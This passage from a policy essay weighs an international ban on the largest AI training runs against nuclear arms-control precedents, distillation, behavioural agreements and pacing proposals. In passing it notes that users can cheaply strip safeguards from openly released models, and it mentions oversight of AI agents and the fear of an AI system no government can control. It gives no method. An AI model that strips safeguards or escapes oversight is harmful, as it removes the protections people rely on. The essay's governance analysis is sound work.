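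AI models are also much easier to spread than bombs. The illicit network of A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, sold nuclear technology to several countries, but a buyer still had to produce the uranium. Anyone who obtains a complete AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero note that once developers release a model openly, they can do little to stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards.

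A rival may not even need the model itself, because it could train another model on the stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute spent on the stronger model also contributes to the distilled model's performance. A treaty that counted only the operations in the final training run would therefore underestimate what a distilled model could do.

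But distillation mainly helps developers who are behind catch up. It is a serious problem for a policy of keeping China or terrorists away from the best models. It does less harm to a ban that stops everyone at the present level, because there would be no stronger models to learn from unless a company secretly kept one.

*Silicon Sovereigns* raises a related objection to the nuclear comparison, that bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons are likely to be neither. This is a good objection to a treaty banning every military use of AI. It applies less to a ban on the largest training runs, which still need thousands of expensive chips, though it will apply more as the number of chips needed falls.

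Klyman and Piliero would rather copy agreements that restrict behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions and provocations between their ships, without limiting the ships themselves. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal commercial secrets. Similar rules could cover AI propaganda or require warning before a large training run. They would be useful if the main danger is what governments do with AI, but most supporters of a ban have in mind a system that no government can control, and the rules would not help much against that.

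### Whether pacing rules would lead to a ban

Many supporters of a ban accept that governments will start with something weaker. Scher and colleagues propose a series of stages and argue that arms control has usually developed this way. The history of inspection supports them, and Baker finds that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and later all declared nuclear facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, it also began to look for undeclared facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 before extending them to long-range missiles.

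Robichaud also tells reformers not to despair if the first rules look weak. The NPT was "more signal than barrier" in its early years, and became strong only after about three decades and several shocks. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan. After the plan failed, governments created the IAEA and tried partial measures, which may be more feasible than giving one authority a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

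These examples show that governments can strengthen a weak prohibition, but not that limits on an activity turn into a prohibition. From the beginning, the NPT forbade most countries to build the bomb, and later measures made that rule easier to enforce. The agreements that only limited the superpowers' arsenals never led to their elimination, and after Reykjavik the 50% cut replaced more ambitious plans. If AI follows the same pattern, a weak ban that Washington and Beijing both supported would be a better start than a strict rule about how fast companies may develop AI.

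There may not be three decades to improve an AI ban either. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a rule that covers today's dangerous training runs could, within a year or two, miss runs that produce equally capable models.

Pacing rules could still provide some of what a ban would need. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access like that of its own risk assessors. Governments would need similar information to tell whether a company had stopped. But successful pacing rules could also weaken the demand for a ban, as the 1963 treaty on atmospheric testing weakened the protests against nuclear weapons. Whether that would be a loss depends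 on whether companies can make superintelligence safe, which the nuclear record doesn't show.

The design of a pacing rule would affect whether it led toward a ban or away from one. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would end automatically, whether or not anyone had learned how to control the next model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a ban, in which companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

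If that milestone never came, the companies would have to stop indefinitely. But the limits would be voluntary, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. So a company could stay within Pachocki's loss limit and still build a much more capable model, unless the other measurements showed the improvement.
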